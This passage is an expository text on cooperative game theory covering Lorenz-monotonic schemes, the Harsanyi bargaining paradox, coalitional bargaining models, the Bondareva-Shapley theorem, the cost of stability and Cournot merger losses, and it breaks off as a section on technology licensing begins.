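Where no population monotonic scheme exists, the players may still be able to protect a group as a whole. Izquierdo and colleagues propose a weaker condition based on the Lorenz criterion, a standard way to compare income distributions. When others join a coalition S, the lowest payoff among S's original members must not fall, nor may the sum of their two lowest payoffs, their three lowest, and so on up to the total for all of S. The member with the lowest payoff may be a different person after the others join.

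The four-player glove game has a scheme of this kind, in which the owner of the scarce glove takes everything in each group of three and each player gets 1/2 when all four join. If R2 joins L1, L2 and R1, the payoffs of L1 and L2 rise from 0 to 1/2, while R1's falls from 1 to 1/2. But the lowest payoff among these three rises from 0 to 1/2, the total of the two lowest rises from 0 to 1, and the total of all three rises from 1 to 3/2.

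Izquierdo and colleagues prove that schemes of this kind can support any core division in any glove game. The protection may mean little to individual players. In their scheme, L1 gets everything when trading with R1 alone and nothing once L2 joins, while R1 goes from nothing to everything. The pair's payoffs are still 0 and 1, so nothing has changed under the Lorenz criterion. The Shapley value fails even this weaker condition in the three-player glove game, because the lower payoff in the pair drops from 1/2 to 1/6.

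The total for all members of S must still not fall, so the scheme pays every coalition a core division. But total balance does not guarantee that such a scheme exists. In one of the paper's examples, players 1, 2 and 3 must get 1 each when they form their own coalition, because any two of them can earn 2 and all three earn 3. When player 4 joins, the earnings rise to at least 6, but players 1, 2 and 4 can earn the same amount without player 3. Every core division therefore gives player 3 nothing, and the lowest payoff among the original three falls from 1 to 0.

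Another weaker requirement is that no member's payoff falls when players join in one particular order. Çiftçi and colleagues studied this for simple games, in which every coalition is worth 0 or 1 and a coalition worth 1 keeps that value when others join. They proved that such an order exists for the Shapley payoffs if and only if at least one player has a veto, meaning that every coalition without that player is worth 0.

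Once a coalition has earned the 1, it has nothing more to gain, so any newcomer who gets a positive payoff must take it from an existing member. To avoid such losses, the players must join in an order that earns nothing until everyone who could help to earn the 1 has joined. In the three-player glove game, R must therefore join last, when L1 and L2 still have nothing to lose. If R joins earlier, whichever of L1 and L2 pairs with R first loses payoff when the other joins.

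### Players who bargain as one unit can lose

So far, joining a coalition has meant working with more people, but it can also mean bargaining together, as workers do through a union or countries through a trade bloc. When two players appoint one negotiator, the characteristic function stays the same, but the bargaining has one fewer party. One might expect the two to gain from this, or at least not to lose.

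Suppose three players earn 1 if they all agree and nothing otherwise. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/3, so players 1 and 2 get 2/3 between them. If players 1 and 2 merge into one unit, that unit and player 3 must agree to earn the 1, and the Shapley value gives each party 1/2. The merger therefore lowers the combined payoff of players 1 and 2 from 2/3 to 1/2. John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and later writers call it the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox.

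This game is convex, so under the Shapley value no player's payoff falls when another joins the coalition. However, convexity does not ensure that players gain by bargaining together.

When players 1 and 2 merge, player 3 can no longer arrive between them, so player 3 comes last in half of the orders of arrival instead of a third. In this game, arriving last is worth 1 to player 3, and arriving in the middle is worth nothing.

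In other games, player 3 adds the most when arriving in the middle, and in those games merging helps players 1 and 2. If any two of the three can earn 1, player 3 adds 1 in the middle and nothing when arriving first or last. The merged pair can earn 1 without player 3, so its total payoff rises from 2/3 to 1. The two owners of left gloves would also gain by merging, because they would stop competing with each other for R.

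| Game | Players who merge | Their total when separate | Their total when merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Any two can earn 1 | 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Three-player glove game | L1 and L2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Builders' game | 1 and 2 | 51 | 54 |

For three players, comparing the two averages for player 3 gives a simple formula. If players 1 and 2 merge, their total payoff changes by −C/6, where

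C = [v(N) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3)] − [v(12) − v(1) − v(2)].

The first bracket measures how much more players 1 and 2 add together than separately when player 3 is present, and the second measures the same difference when player 3 is absent. Merging therefore raises their joint payoff if player 3's presence makes them less useful to each other, and lowers it if they become more useful. For the builders, C is −18, so the merged pair gains 3. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived a condition of this type for games with any number of players, for the Shapley value and for other rules based on orders of arrival.

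A small change in one coalition's worth can turn a gain from merging into a loss. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) discusses an economy in which players 1 and 2 earn 5/2 as a pair if everyone has the same information, but only 2 if they have private information and cannot trust each other to report it truthfully. All other worths are the same in both cases. By merging, each of the two gains 1/32 when information is shared and loses 1/96 when it is private.

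These payoffs come from the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977 for players who form bargaining units. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal contributions, but it counts only the orders in which the members of each unit arrive one after another. When all three players must agree and players 1 and 2 form a unit, each of the two gets 1/4 and player 3 gets 1/2.

### Whether the paradox depends on how units bargain

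Vidal-Puga reports Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues's argument that a merger benefits outsiders because it reduces several "rights to talk" to one. In a bargaining process that leads to the Owen value, a right to talk is a chance to make a proposal. Each unit has the same chance, whatever its size, so two players who merge share one chance.

Vidal-Puga changed the process so that a unit's chance of making the final proposal is proportional to its number of members. When all three players must agree, each then gets 1/3 whether or not players 1 and 2 merge, so the paradox disappears. In the economy with private information, players 1 and 2 gain by merging instead of losing.

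A drawback of this solution is that a player can gain by recruiting someone who contributes nothing except another chance to make proposals. Suppose players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together and player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. Without mergers, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. If player 2 forms a unit with player 3, the formula for Vidal-Puga's process gives 1/3 to player 1, 7/12 to player 2 and 1/12 to player 3. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that a player who adds nothing to a coalition's earnings may still have bargaining power. Readers who think payoffs should reflect only contributions will find this hard to accept.

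Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, describe a family of solutions that includes both ways of treating units. A group with c members has bargaining power proportional to cᵃ, where a is a constant of zero or more. If three players must all agree and they divide 1 in proportion to bargaining power, the merged pair gets

2ᵃ / (2ᵃ + 1).

With a = 0, every group has equal power and the pair gets 1/2. With a = 1, power is proportional to size and the pair gets 2/3, the same total its members would get separately. Merging is profitable only if a is greater than 1. The characteristic function does not determine the right value of a, because it specifies what coalitions earn and not how they negotiate. There is a good case for a = 0 if the pair has a single negotiator with a single veto, but a = 1 seems more reasonable if each member must still approve the agreement separately.

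Players who expect to lose by bargaining together may refuse to. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga let each member of a unit decide whether to stay in it or bargain alone, and everyone then receives the Owen value. In the game where all three must agree, either member of the merged pair can raise their own payoff from 1/4 to 1/3 by leaving. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that if the members of one unit change their decisions one at a time, each only when the change immediately raises their own payoff, they eventually reach a point where nobody wants to change again. They compare this setup with the party groups in the European Parliament, whose member parties work together on some issues but can act separately on others.

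## Whether the coalition of all players forms and holds

Every super-additive game is cohesive, so no partition of the players into coalitions has a higher total worth than the grand coalition's, v(N). The grand coalition is therefore always efficient, which in economics means that it achieves the highest possible total.

Theorists often assume that the grand coalition forms and go straight to dividing v(N). Lindahl calls this a basic assumption of the theory. But the grand coalition's efficiency concerns only the total payoff, and players care about their own payoffs. Some may prefer a smaller coalition that earns less but divides the amount among fewer members. Even if the grand coalition forms, some members may do better by leaving.

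### Two players who meet without the third

The grand coalition may not form even in a super-additive game, though Aumann and Dreze admit that the case for it sounds compelling. They give a counterexample by Michael Maschler in which three players each earn nothing alone, any pair earns 8, and all three together earn 9.

Suppose players 1 and 2 meet without player 3. Over lunch, they can agree to work as a pair and take 4 each. If they invited player 3, all three would be in identical positions and would presumably get 3 each. Players 1 and 2 therefore leave player 3 out, and the three players earn 8 in total instead of 9.

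Everyone would gain if player 3 joined for a payoff of 1/2 and players 1 and 2 took 4.25 each. But Aumann and Dreze expect players 1 and 2 not to risk making this offer, because once player 3 joins the talks, the situation is "wide open". Player 3 could offer player 1 a payoff of 5 to form a pair without player 2, keeping a payoff of 3. Player 2 would then have to outbid player 3, and players 1 and 2 would each risk ending up alone with nothing.

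A pair can form without a chance meeting, because a player who expects 4 in a pair and 3 in a group of three has a reason to look for one partner and avoid a meeting of all three.

Players may also stay apart for reasons the characteristic function leaves out. Aumann and Dreze suggest that the United States could probably employ every academic in a small country like Israel at a much higher salary, but many would rather live at home. A modeller could subtract the value of living at home from what these academics would earn abroad. But in salary negotiations this would penalise the people most attached to their country, because they could not credibly threaten to leave. Colleagues might therefore agree to keep such preferences out of the bargaining.

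### Bargaining by offers and refusals

Maschler's example relies on a guess about how three players would bargain if they met. Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, replaced such guesses with explicit rules. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, restates and extends their model:

1. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth.
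2. The other members of the proposed coalition answer in turn. If they all accept, the coalition forms permanently and the remaining players go on bargaining.
3. If someone refuses, the first player to do so makes the next proposal, one round later.

A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth δ now, where δ is less than 1 but close to 1 for patient players. The results concern stationary equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing strategy and each player's behaviour depends only on who is still bargaining and what is on offer.

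In Maschler's game, let x be the payoff of whoever makes the proposal. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. A proposer must therefore pay each partner δx. With one partner, the proposer keeps 8 − δx, so

x = 8 − δx, which gives x = 8 / (1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 4.21 and the partner 3.79. Including both other players would mean giving each of them 3.79, leaving the proposer only 1.42 of the 9. Every proposer therefore chooses a pair, and as δ approaches 1, both members' payoffs approach 4. The result is the same as at Maschler's lunch, but it doesn't depend on two players meeting by chance.

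Maschler's players leave 1 unearned even though they have all the relevant information and can make binding agreements, the two conditions under which economists who follow Ronald Coase expect an efficient outcome. Ray traces the problem to the right to make a counteroffer. If only player 1 could make offers, player 1 would include everyone, give the others next to nothing and keep almost all of the 9. When the others can refuse and make their own offers, the proposer has to give each new partner a substantial share, which may be more than the partner adds.

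Ray proves a general condition for games in which every merger produces a gain. If the players are patient enough, they form the grand coalition at once, whoever proposes first, exactly when no smaller coalition earns more per member:

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/|S| for every coalition S.

The three builders do not meet this condition. Builders 2 and 3 average 34 each as a pair, but all three together average only 32. If builder 2 or 3 proposes first, these two form a pair, take about 34 each and leave builder 1 with 10. If builder 1 proposes first, forming the grand coalition would mean paying the others about 34 each and keeping only 28 of the 96. Builder 1 does better by pairing with builder 3, keeping about 30 of their 64 and leaving builder 2 with 20. The builders therefore earn a total of 78 or 84 instead of 96. For all three to work together whoever proposes first, their total would have to be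 at least 102.

### A non-empty core is not enough

Chatterjee and colleagues proved that when patient players form the grand coalition immediately, their payoffs are close to a division in the core. Therefore, if the core is empty, patient players never form the grand coalition immediately under these rules, whoever proposes first.

The converse fails, as the builders' game shows. Ray gives a simpler example with an employer and two workers. The employer can produce 1 with either worker and, say, 1.4 with both, while nobody can produce anything without the employer. The core contains the division that gives everything to the employer, so it is non-empty. But a worker who can refuse an offer and make the next one gets about 1/2. The second worker would add 0.4 to output but would have to be paid about 0.5, so the employer hires only one. If the second worker added more than 0.5, the employer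 would hire both.

Convexity helps more. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that patient players have an efficient equilibrium in a strictly convex game, where the inequality that defines convexity is strict whether or not the coalitions overlap. Ray's version of the result guarantees efficiency for at least one choice of first proposer, but not necessarily for all.

Who proposes first can affect whether the grand coalition forms, even in a very simple convex game. In another of Ray's examples, players 1 and 2 earn 3 as a pair, all three players earn 4, and every other coalition earns nothing. Players 1 and 2 can get about 1.5 each as a pair, which is more than an equal three-way share of 4, so neither of them proposes to include player 3. But if player 3 proposes first, they can offer the others 1.5 each, keep 1 and form the grand coalition.

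The players may also delay an agreement. In an example adapted from Ray, nobody earns anything alone, any two of players 2, 3 and 4 earn 100 together, and player 1 and any one of them earn 50 together. A larger group earns the most its members could earn by splitting into pairs. Players 2, 3 and 4 can each expect about 50 from a pair without player 1, so player 1 would have to give a partner the entire 50. Player 1 does better by making an offer that the others will refuse. Two of them then form a pair, and player 1 and the remaining player split 50, getting about 25 each.

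Ray does not put much weight on this delay, because it partly results from the rule that player 1 must make a proposal. If player 1 could pass the turn to someone else, nobody would have to make or refuse a hopeless offer.

### How much depends on the rules of bargaining

Ray acknowledges that the nearly equal payoffs within each coalition also depend on the rule for who may make the next offer, so other theorists have tried different rules.

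In Compte and Jehiel's *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (2010), a proposer is chosen at random in every round and only one team can form. An efficient stationary equilibrium again requires more than a non-empty core. If such an equilibrium exists, payoffs approach the core division with the highest product of payoffs as players become more patient. For the builders, that division would be (28, 32, 36).

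In *Bargaining and Buyout* (Lee, 2013), players can buy one another's resources and bargaining rights with upfront payments, so one player could gradually buy out everyone else. Lee nevertheless proved that no efficient stationary equilibrium exists for patient players if some coalition smaller than N has a positive worth and some player adds a positive amount to the grand coalition. Maschler's game, the employer's game and most other games with any gains to share meet these conditions.

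The strongest results in the other direction come from procedures designed to produce the core. *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core* (Reny and Perry, 1992) describes a bargaining process whose equilibrium outcomes are core divisions. Self-interested bargaining can therefore lead to the core under suitable rules, but the result does not show that people will use those rules.

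One can also question the assumption that agreements are permanent. Players 1 and 2 could sign an agreement worth 8 and then negotiate with player 3 over the remaining 1. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies agreements of this kind, which players can build on or cancel. The members of a new agreement divide only what it adds to the total they would earn without it. Everyone therefore gains when all the existing groups sign one overarching agreement.

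Heitzig proves that with three players the grand coalition eventually forms with probability 1. The same is true with more players if they are impatient enough, or if their disagreements over how to divide its payoff are small compared with what each gains from full cooperation. Without such conditions, groups might keep forming and dissolving, because a player can refuse the grand coalition now in the hope of forming it later from more favourable agreements. Heitzig leaves open whether this can go on forever.

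Players 1 and 2 did not invite player 3 to lunch because they feared that talks with player 3 would reopen the division of the whole 9. These results assume that this cannot happen, since Heitzig fixes the 8 as a starting point and lets the players divide only the remaining 1. Whether the grand coalition forms may therefore depend on whether players 1 and 2 can secure their first agreement before negotiating with player 3.

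Heitzig also proves that the grand coalition lasts once the players have reached it, even if any one member can cancel an agreement and the core is empty. In this model, cancelling an agreement also cancels every wider agreement built on it, and players consider everything that may follow before cancelling. The core is a stricter test, in which any group can leave and immediately collect its worth.

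### When every division leaves some pair better off leaving

In Ray's three-player game with equal pairs, suppose each player earns nothing alone, each pair earns a and all three together earn 1. The game is super-additive for every a from 0 to 1, but its core is empty when a exceeds 2/3, because every division then gives at least one pair less than it could earn on its own. In Maschler's game, each pair earns 8/9 as much as all three players, which is more than 2/3, so its core is also empty.

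A pair also earns more per member than the grand coalition exactly when a exceeds 2/3. So in this family of games, the bargaining rules of Chatterjee and colleagues stop producing the grand coalition at the same value of a where the core becomes empty. Ray shows that in any symmetric game, where a coalition's worth depends only on its size, the core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition earns more per member than the grand coalition. The builders' game is not symmetric, so its core can be non-empty even though a pair earns more per member.

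### Balanced weights

The limit of 2/3 comes from the test for balanced games, which compares v(N) with weighted totals of the coalitions' worths. As in the test for population monotonic schemes, let v(S) be what coalition S earns in a full day and its weight w(S) the fraction of the day it works. Balanced weights are then a timetable in which every player works exactly one full day. If each of the three pairs works for half a day, they earn 1.5a in total, which is more than v(N) = 1 when a exceeds 2/3.

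If the core contains a division x, no such timetable can earn more than v(N). To prove this, multiply each core condition x(S) ≥ v(S) by the weight w(S) and add the results:

Σ w(S)·v(S) ≤ Σ w(S)·x(S) = x₁ + … + xₙ = v(N).

The first equality holds because the weights of the coalitions that contain any given player add up to 1, so each player's payoff counts exactly once.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently proved that the test also works in reverse. If no timetable earns more than v(N), then the core is not empty. Their theorem follows from a standard result about linear optimisation, known as duality. Consider the smallest total payout that would give every coalition at least its worth. By duality, this payout equals the most that any timetable can earn:

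smallest p(N) with p(S) ≥ v(S) for every S = largest Σ w(S)·v(S) over balanced weights.

One possible timetable has the grand coalition working all day, which earns v(N). If no timetable earns more, the players can divide v(N) so that every coalition gets at least its worth, and such a division is in the core.

There are infinitely many balanced weights, but a finite number of checks is enough. Ray's lecture notes explain that one need only check minimal balanced collections, which are sets of coalitions that have balanced weights but lose them if any coalitions are removed. Each such collection has only one set of balanced weights. With three players, the minimal collections other than N itself are the ways to split the players into separate groups and the collection of all three pairs. Two pairs such as 12 and 23 cannot be balanced, because players 1 and 3 would each need their pair to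 have weight 1, which would give player 2 a total weight of 2 instead of 1.

### Why only overlapping coalitions matter

Super-additivity shortens the test further, because one can skip every collection containing two coalitions with no member in common. Shapley showed this in 1967, as Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018) recall in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*.

To see why, suppose that a timetable includes two such coalitions, S and T, and let w be the smaller of their weights. Reduce both coalitions' working time by w and let S ∪ T work for that time instead. Every player still works one full day, and total earnings change by

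w·[v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T)],

which is never negative in a super-additive game. The sum of all the weights falls by w, because one coalition now does the work of two.

Among the timetables with the highest earnings, one with the smallest sum of weights cannot contain two coalitions with no player in common, because merging them would reduce the sum without reducing earnings. So in at least one timetable with the highest earnings, every two coalitions share a player.

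With three players, this leaves only the three pairs to check, besides N itself. A super-additive game with three players has a non-empty core exactly when

v(12) + v(13) + v(23) ≤ 2·v(N).

The builders' pairs earn 174 in total, which explains why their core is non-empty only if v(N) is at least 87.

### What it costs to keep everyone together

If the core is empty, an outsider could pay the players to stay together. Bachrach and colleagues describe three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A standard machine costs 5 million dollars and can serve two hospitals, while a larger one costs 9 million and can serve all three. The larger machine is cheaper than two standard ones. But however the hospitals split its cost, some pair pays at least 6 million in total and would rather buy a standard machine for 5 million. If the city pays 1.5 million and each hospital pays 2.5 million, no pair can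 save money by leaving.

Bachrach and colleagues define the cost of stability as the smallest subsidy that makes the grand coalition stable. In Maschler's game, each pair must get at least 8, so the three players need at least 12 in total. They earn only 9, so the subsidy is 3.

To compare games of different sizes, Bachrach and colleagues also divide the total payout needed, including the subsidy, by v(N). This ratio is 1 if the core is not empty and 4/3 in Maschler's game. The ratio depends on the zero point from which worth is measured. If each of Maschler's players also received a fixed 10, the subsidy would still be 3, but the ratio would fall to 42/39. The bounds below apply to games in which no coalition has a negative worth.

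In a monotonic game with n players, keeping them all together can require a total payment of up to n times v(N), the amount they earn together. Paying each player v(N) is always enough, because no coalition is worth more than that. The full amount is needed if every non-empty coalition earns 1. Each player can then earn 1 alone and must get at least 1 to stay, so the players need n in total, although together they earn only 1.

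This game is far from super-additive. In a super-additive game, the ratio is never more than √n. With 100 players, the limit therefore falls from 100 to 10. The proof builds on the result about overlapping coalitions:

1. The total payout needed equals the highest earnings of any timetable, and one timetable with these earnings contains only overlapping coalitions.
2. A super-additive game with no negative worths is monotonic, so no coalition in the timetable is worth more than v(N). The total payout is therefore at most v(N) times the sum of the weights, and it remains to show that this sum is at most √n.
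3. Suppose that some coalition T in the timetable has at most √n members. For each member of T, add up the weights of the coalitions that contain that member. Each of these sums is 1, so together they equal the number of members of T. Every coalition in the timetable overlaps T, so this total counts every weight at least once. The sum of the weights is therefore at most √n.
4. Suppose instead that every coalition in the timetable has more than √n members. Multiply each coalition's weight by its number of members and add up the results. The total is n, because each of the n players works one full day. Since every weight has been multiplied by more than √n, the weights themselves must add up to less than √n.

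### A game with seven players

Bachrach and colleagues use finite projective planes to show that the limit cannot be much lower. A finite projective plane is an arrangement of points and lines in which any two lines meet in exactly one point. The smallest has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line and three lines through each point. Let the points be players, and let the lines be these groups:

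124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267, 137.

A coalition earns 1 if it contains all three players of at least one line, and nothing otherwise. Two separate coalitions can't both earn 1, because any two lines share a player. Merging two separate coalitions therefore never reduces their total earnings, so the game is super-additive.

The grand coalition holds together only if each line gets at least 1, so the payoffs on the seven lines must add up to at least 7. Every player is on three lines, so this sum counts each payoff three times, and the total payout must be at least 7/3. Paying each player 1/3 is enough. The seven players together earn only 1, so an outsider would have to add 4/3.

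The general limit for seven players is √7, about 2.65. Larger projective planes give similar games with more players, in which the ratio is always more than √n − 1.

Further restrictions on the game lower the maximum ratio. In a symmetric super-additive game, the ratio is at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. Majority voting with an odd number of voters has a ratio of exactly 2n/(n + 1). With seven voters, any four can earn 1, so each voter must get 1/4 and the total is 1.75. The ratio is also less than 2 in super-additive weighted voting games, where each player has a number of votes and a coalition earns 1 if its votes reach a fixed quota.

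| Seven-player games with no negative worths | Total payout needed, as a multiple of v(N) |
|---|---|
| Monotonic | up to 7 |
| Super-additive | at most 2.65, and 2 1/3 in the projective-plane game |
| Super-additive weighted voting | less than 2 |
| Super-additive and symmetric | up to 1.75 |
| Convex | 1 |

An authority could charge a fixed fee to any coalition that leaves, instead of paying the players to stay. In Maschler's game, an equal division gives each pair 6, so a fee of 2 is enough to stop a pair from leaving to earn 8, whereas the subsidy needed is 3. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in super-additive games the smallest sufficient subsidy is at most √n times the smallest sufficient fee. In the projective-plane game, an equal division gives each line 3/7, so the fee needed is 4/7, compared with a subsidy of 4/3. The authority collects no fee if everyone stays, but it needs the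 power to make a departing coalition pay.

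## How super-additivity fails and what then goes wrong

Aumann and Dreze grant that super-additivity is "intuitively rather compelling", but say that a game taken from real life could lack it because acting together may be difficult, costly or illegal, or because the players may not want to do it. Each obstacle breaks some premise of the argument that a merged group can always do what its parts did separately.

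### Mergers that are illegal, costly or unwanted

A competition law that bans groups of k or more firms violates the assumption that coalitions can always merge. Aumann and Dreze suggest giving every coalition of k or more members a worth of −∞. Two smaller coalitions that would together reach k members then lose by merging, so the game is not super-additive. The −∞ is a device to ensure that no coalition of this size is worthwhile, not an actual payment. However, if the law bans the grand coalition, the last player to join adds −∞, so the Shapley value of the whole game no longer gives finite payoffs.

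If a merger is legal but costly, the members can still carry out their old plans, but they earn less from them. Suppose that three traders earn 3 each alone. To work together, they must run a joint office, which brings in no new business and costs 2 for a pair and 3 for all three. A pair then earns 4 instead of 6, and all three earn 6 instead of 9. If the traders could sign an agreement without renting the office, no merger would reduce their total earnings. A cost therefore breaks super-additivity only if the members can't avoid it by signing an agreement and continuing to work separately.

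Players may also dislike working together. For example, a left-wing party that governs with a right-wing one may lose supporters, and a modeller can subtract this loss from the coalition's worth.

Aumann and Dreze's two farmers lose money for a different reason: each works with less care and energy once they share the proceeds. Aumann and Dreze give no figures, but a simple example illustrates the loss. Suppose a farmer who puts in effort e harvests e and bears a cost of e²/2. A farmer working alone chooses e = 1 and earns 1/2. If two farmers split their joint harvest equally, each gets only half of what extra effort produces, so each chooses e = 1/2. Together they harvest 1 at a cost of 1/4 and earn 3/4, compared with a total of 1 when they worked apart.

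The merged farm may also divide the work more efficiently, as Aumann and Dreze note. If this multiplies the harvest from any given effort by b, the pair earns 3b²/4. Merging then leaves them better off only if b is at least 1.155, an improvement of more than 15%.

The farmers lose because they share the harvest, not because they work side by side. If one paid the other a fixed sum agreed in advance, each could keep their own harvest and would work as hard as before. A contract that specified each farmer's effort would also prevent the loss, if they could check each other's work.

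Restrictions on payments can even stop a game from having transferable utility. If a tenth of any sum is lost when one member pays another, a coalition's total earnings depend on how its members divide them, so no single number gives the coalition's worth.

### Obstacles to a coalition also weaken threats to form it

Theorists traditionally cited poor communication, competition law and personal ties as direct explanations of why players split into separate groups. Aumann and Dreze reject this approach, arguing that a law that prevents a coalition from forming also prevents the players from using that coalition as a threat when they bargain.

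Suppose the law forbids builders 2 and 3 in the builders' game to belong to the same firm. Builders 1 and 3 work as a pair and earn 64, while builder 2 earns 20 alone. Builder 1 could instead join builder 2, pay them the 20 they earn alone, and keep 22 of the pair's 42. Builder 3 could earn 30 alone, so builder 1 can expect between 22 and 34 of the 64.

Suppose a modeller uses the law to explain why builders 2 and 3 are in separate firms, but leaves v(23) at 68. In the model, builder 3 can then threaten to join builder 2, pay them 20 and keep 48. Builders 1 and 3 would need at least 22 + 48 = 70 between them, so no division of their 64 would satisfy both. The modeller would conclude that their firm must break up, which is wrong because the law rules out the threat.

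Aumann and Dreze argue that if personal ties affect which groups form, they should also affect the bargaining. Ties might affect only the groups if people chose partners from among friends, family or compatriots but would leave them for any material gain. Aumann and Dreze reply that ties would then count for next to nothing, and that most people value them more highly. Even someone who ranks money first should apply that ranking to the whole problem, instead of using ties to choose the groups and money to divide the payoffs.

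Aumann and Dreze therefore include such obstacles in the characteristic function. The resulting game is often not super-additive, and if some partition earns more than v(N), the players have good reason to form separate groups. They may still fail to form the best ones, since players who cannot communicate well enough to merge may also be unable to find the partition with the highest total. Aumann and Dreze leave out of the function considerations that are hard to measure or that the players agree to ignore, such as the academics' attachment to their home country.

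### Two firms merge and a third expands

A merger can also lose money because outsiders may respond to it, even if it is legal, costs nothing and leaves everyone working as hard as before. The standard example comes from Antoine Cournot's model of competition, in which each firm chooses the output that earns it the most profit, given what the others produce.

Suppose that identical firms can produce at no cost and that the price is 1 minus their total output. With m independent sellers, each produces 1/(m + 1). The others then produce (m − 1)/(m + 1) in total, so a seller who produces q gets a price of 2/(m + 1) − q. Its earnings, q times this price, are highest at q = 1/(m + 1). The price is then also 1/(m + 1), and each seller earns

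1 / (m + 1)².

Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, give the formula for any linear demand and constant unit cost, which multiply these earnings by a constant. For three firms it gives:

| Independent sellers | Price | Each seller earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| The pair 12, and 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| All three as one | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Firms 1 and 2 together earn 2/16, or 0.125, when separate but only 1/9, or about 0.111, when merged. Firm 3's earnings rise from 0.0625 to about 0.111, although it took no part in the merger. Work on mergers had overlooked this consequence of Cournot's model until *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) drew attention to it.

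If the merged pair kept producing 1/2, as its members did before, firm 3 would keep producing 1/4 and nobody would lose. But if firm 3 stayed at 1/4, the pair would do best to cut its output to 3/8, which would earn it 9/64, or about 0.141. Firm 3 expects the cut and expands, which gives the pair a reason to cut further, until each of the two sellers produces 1/3. A promise to keep producing 1/2 would help the pair if firm 3 believed it, but firm 3 would not, because the pair could gain by breaking it. The merged firms therefore cannot protect themselves by choosing not to coordinate.

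In larger markets, even mergers of most of the firms can lose money. If k of n firms merge, n − k + 1 sellers remain, so the merger pays only if

1 / (n − k + 2)² > k / (n + 1)².

With five firms, a merger of four exactly breaks even. With ten, a merger of eight loses money, but a merger of nine is profitable.

These losses depend on the demand curve. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies one under which any group of firms gains by merging, even if the merger saves no costs. The losses also depend on how firms compete. If firms set prices for similar but not identical products, outsiders usually respond to a merger by raising their own prices, which helps the merged firms.

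### One market, three characteristic functions

Whether the three firms' game is super-additive depends on how the modeller defines a coalition's worth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern define it as the most a coalition can guarantee itself when outsiders do as much harm as they can. Any outsider could produce 1 and push the price to zero, so single firms and pairs can guarantee themselves no profit. A modeller who expects outsiders to pursue their own interest must decide whether they act separately or together.

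| What outsiders do | One firm | Two firms | All three | Super-additive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause as much harm as they can | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Compete separately | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | No |
| Compete as one firm | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/4 | No |

The choice also changes what the firms can agree on. If outsiders are hostile, the core contains every division of the 1/4 that gives no firm a negative payoff. If outsiders compete separately, the core contains every division that gives each firm at least 1/16. If outsiders always merge, the three stand-alone worths add up to 1/3, more than v(N) = 1/4, so the game has no imputations.

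The three firms cannot actually earn that total of 1/3, because a firm earns 1/9 alone only if the other two have merged, and this cannot be true of all three at once. Each number in the bottom row is correct for some arrangement of the market, but putting them in one characteristic function assumes that they can all be correct at once.

Ray and Vohra call the task of working out how outsiders will group themselves the "prediction problem". They argue that theorists should derive the answer from the outsiders' own interests rather than assume it. In this market the answer is easy. If firm 1 leaves the grand coalition, firms 2 and 3 can earn a total of 1/9 as a pair or 2/16 separately, so they will separate, and firm 1 should expect 1/16. The prediction is much harder in larger markets, where the remaining firms have more ways to regroup.

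### Recording a worth for every partition

When a coalition's earnings depend on how outsiders group themselves, one number per coalition may not be enough. Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, proposed a richer description. A partition function gives a worth

v(S; π)

to each coalition S in each partition π of the players that contains S. Firm 3 alone is worth 1/16 if firms 1 and 2 are separate and 1/9 if they have merged. A characteristic function is the special case in which v(S; π) is the same for every π.

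Ray and Vohra derive a partition function from a strategic game by assuming that the members of each coalition can make binding agreements with one another but not with other coalitions. Each coalition then competes as a single player, and its equilibrium payoff is its worth in that partition. They apply the method to customs unions that set tariffs, groups that pay for a public good and groups that spend money on political contests.

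The extra detail makes the description much longer. Three players need 10 numbers instead of 7, and ten players need 562,595 instead of 1,023.

Some laws also have to be described this way. Aumann and Dreze mention a law that requires the players to form a minimum number of coalitions. If four firms must form at least three coalitions, firms 1 and 2 may merge only if firms 3 and 4 stay separate, so their merger can't be classed as legal or illegal on its own.

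Super-additivity also guarantees less with a partition function. Suppose that three players earn 4 each when all are separate. If two of them merge, the pair earns 9 and the third player earns nothing. All three together earn 10. Any two groups that merge gain, since 9 is more than 4 + 4 and 10 is more than 9 + 0. Yet the grand coalition earns 2 less than the three separate players earn in total, because the pair gains only 1 from the first merger while the outsider loses 4. This could not happen with a characteristic function, where a merger does not change what outsiders earn.

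One response is to assume a stronger condition, that any number of groups gain by merging all at once. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies bargaining under this condition, with a randomly chosen proposer. The players agree without delay but may still form inefficient coalitions.

### Licensing a technology to a rival

Outside effects and legal restrictions can also combine. Ferrer, Owen and Valognes (2011), in *Endogenous Coalitions Formations Through Technology Transfers and Fair Prices*, study firms that may share a technology but must compete because competition law forbids mergers. In their example, the price is 10 minus total output, and firms 1 to 4 have unit costs of 0, 1, 2 and 3. All members of a coalition produce at the lowest unit cost among them.

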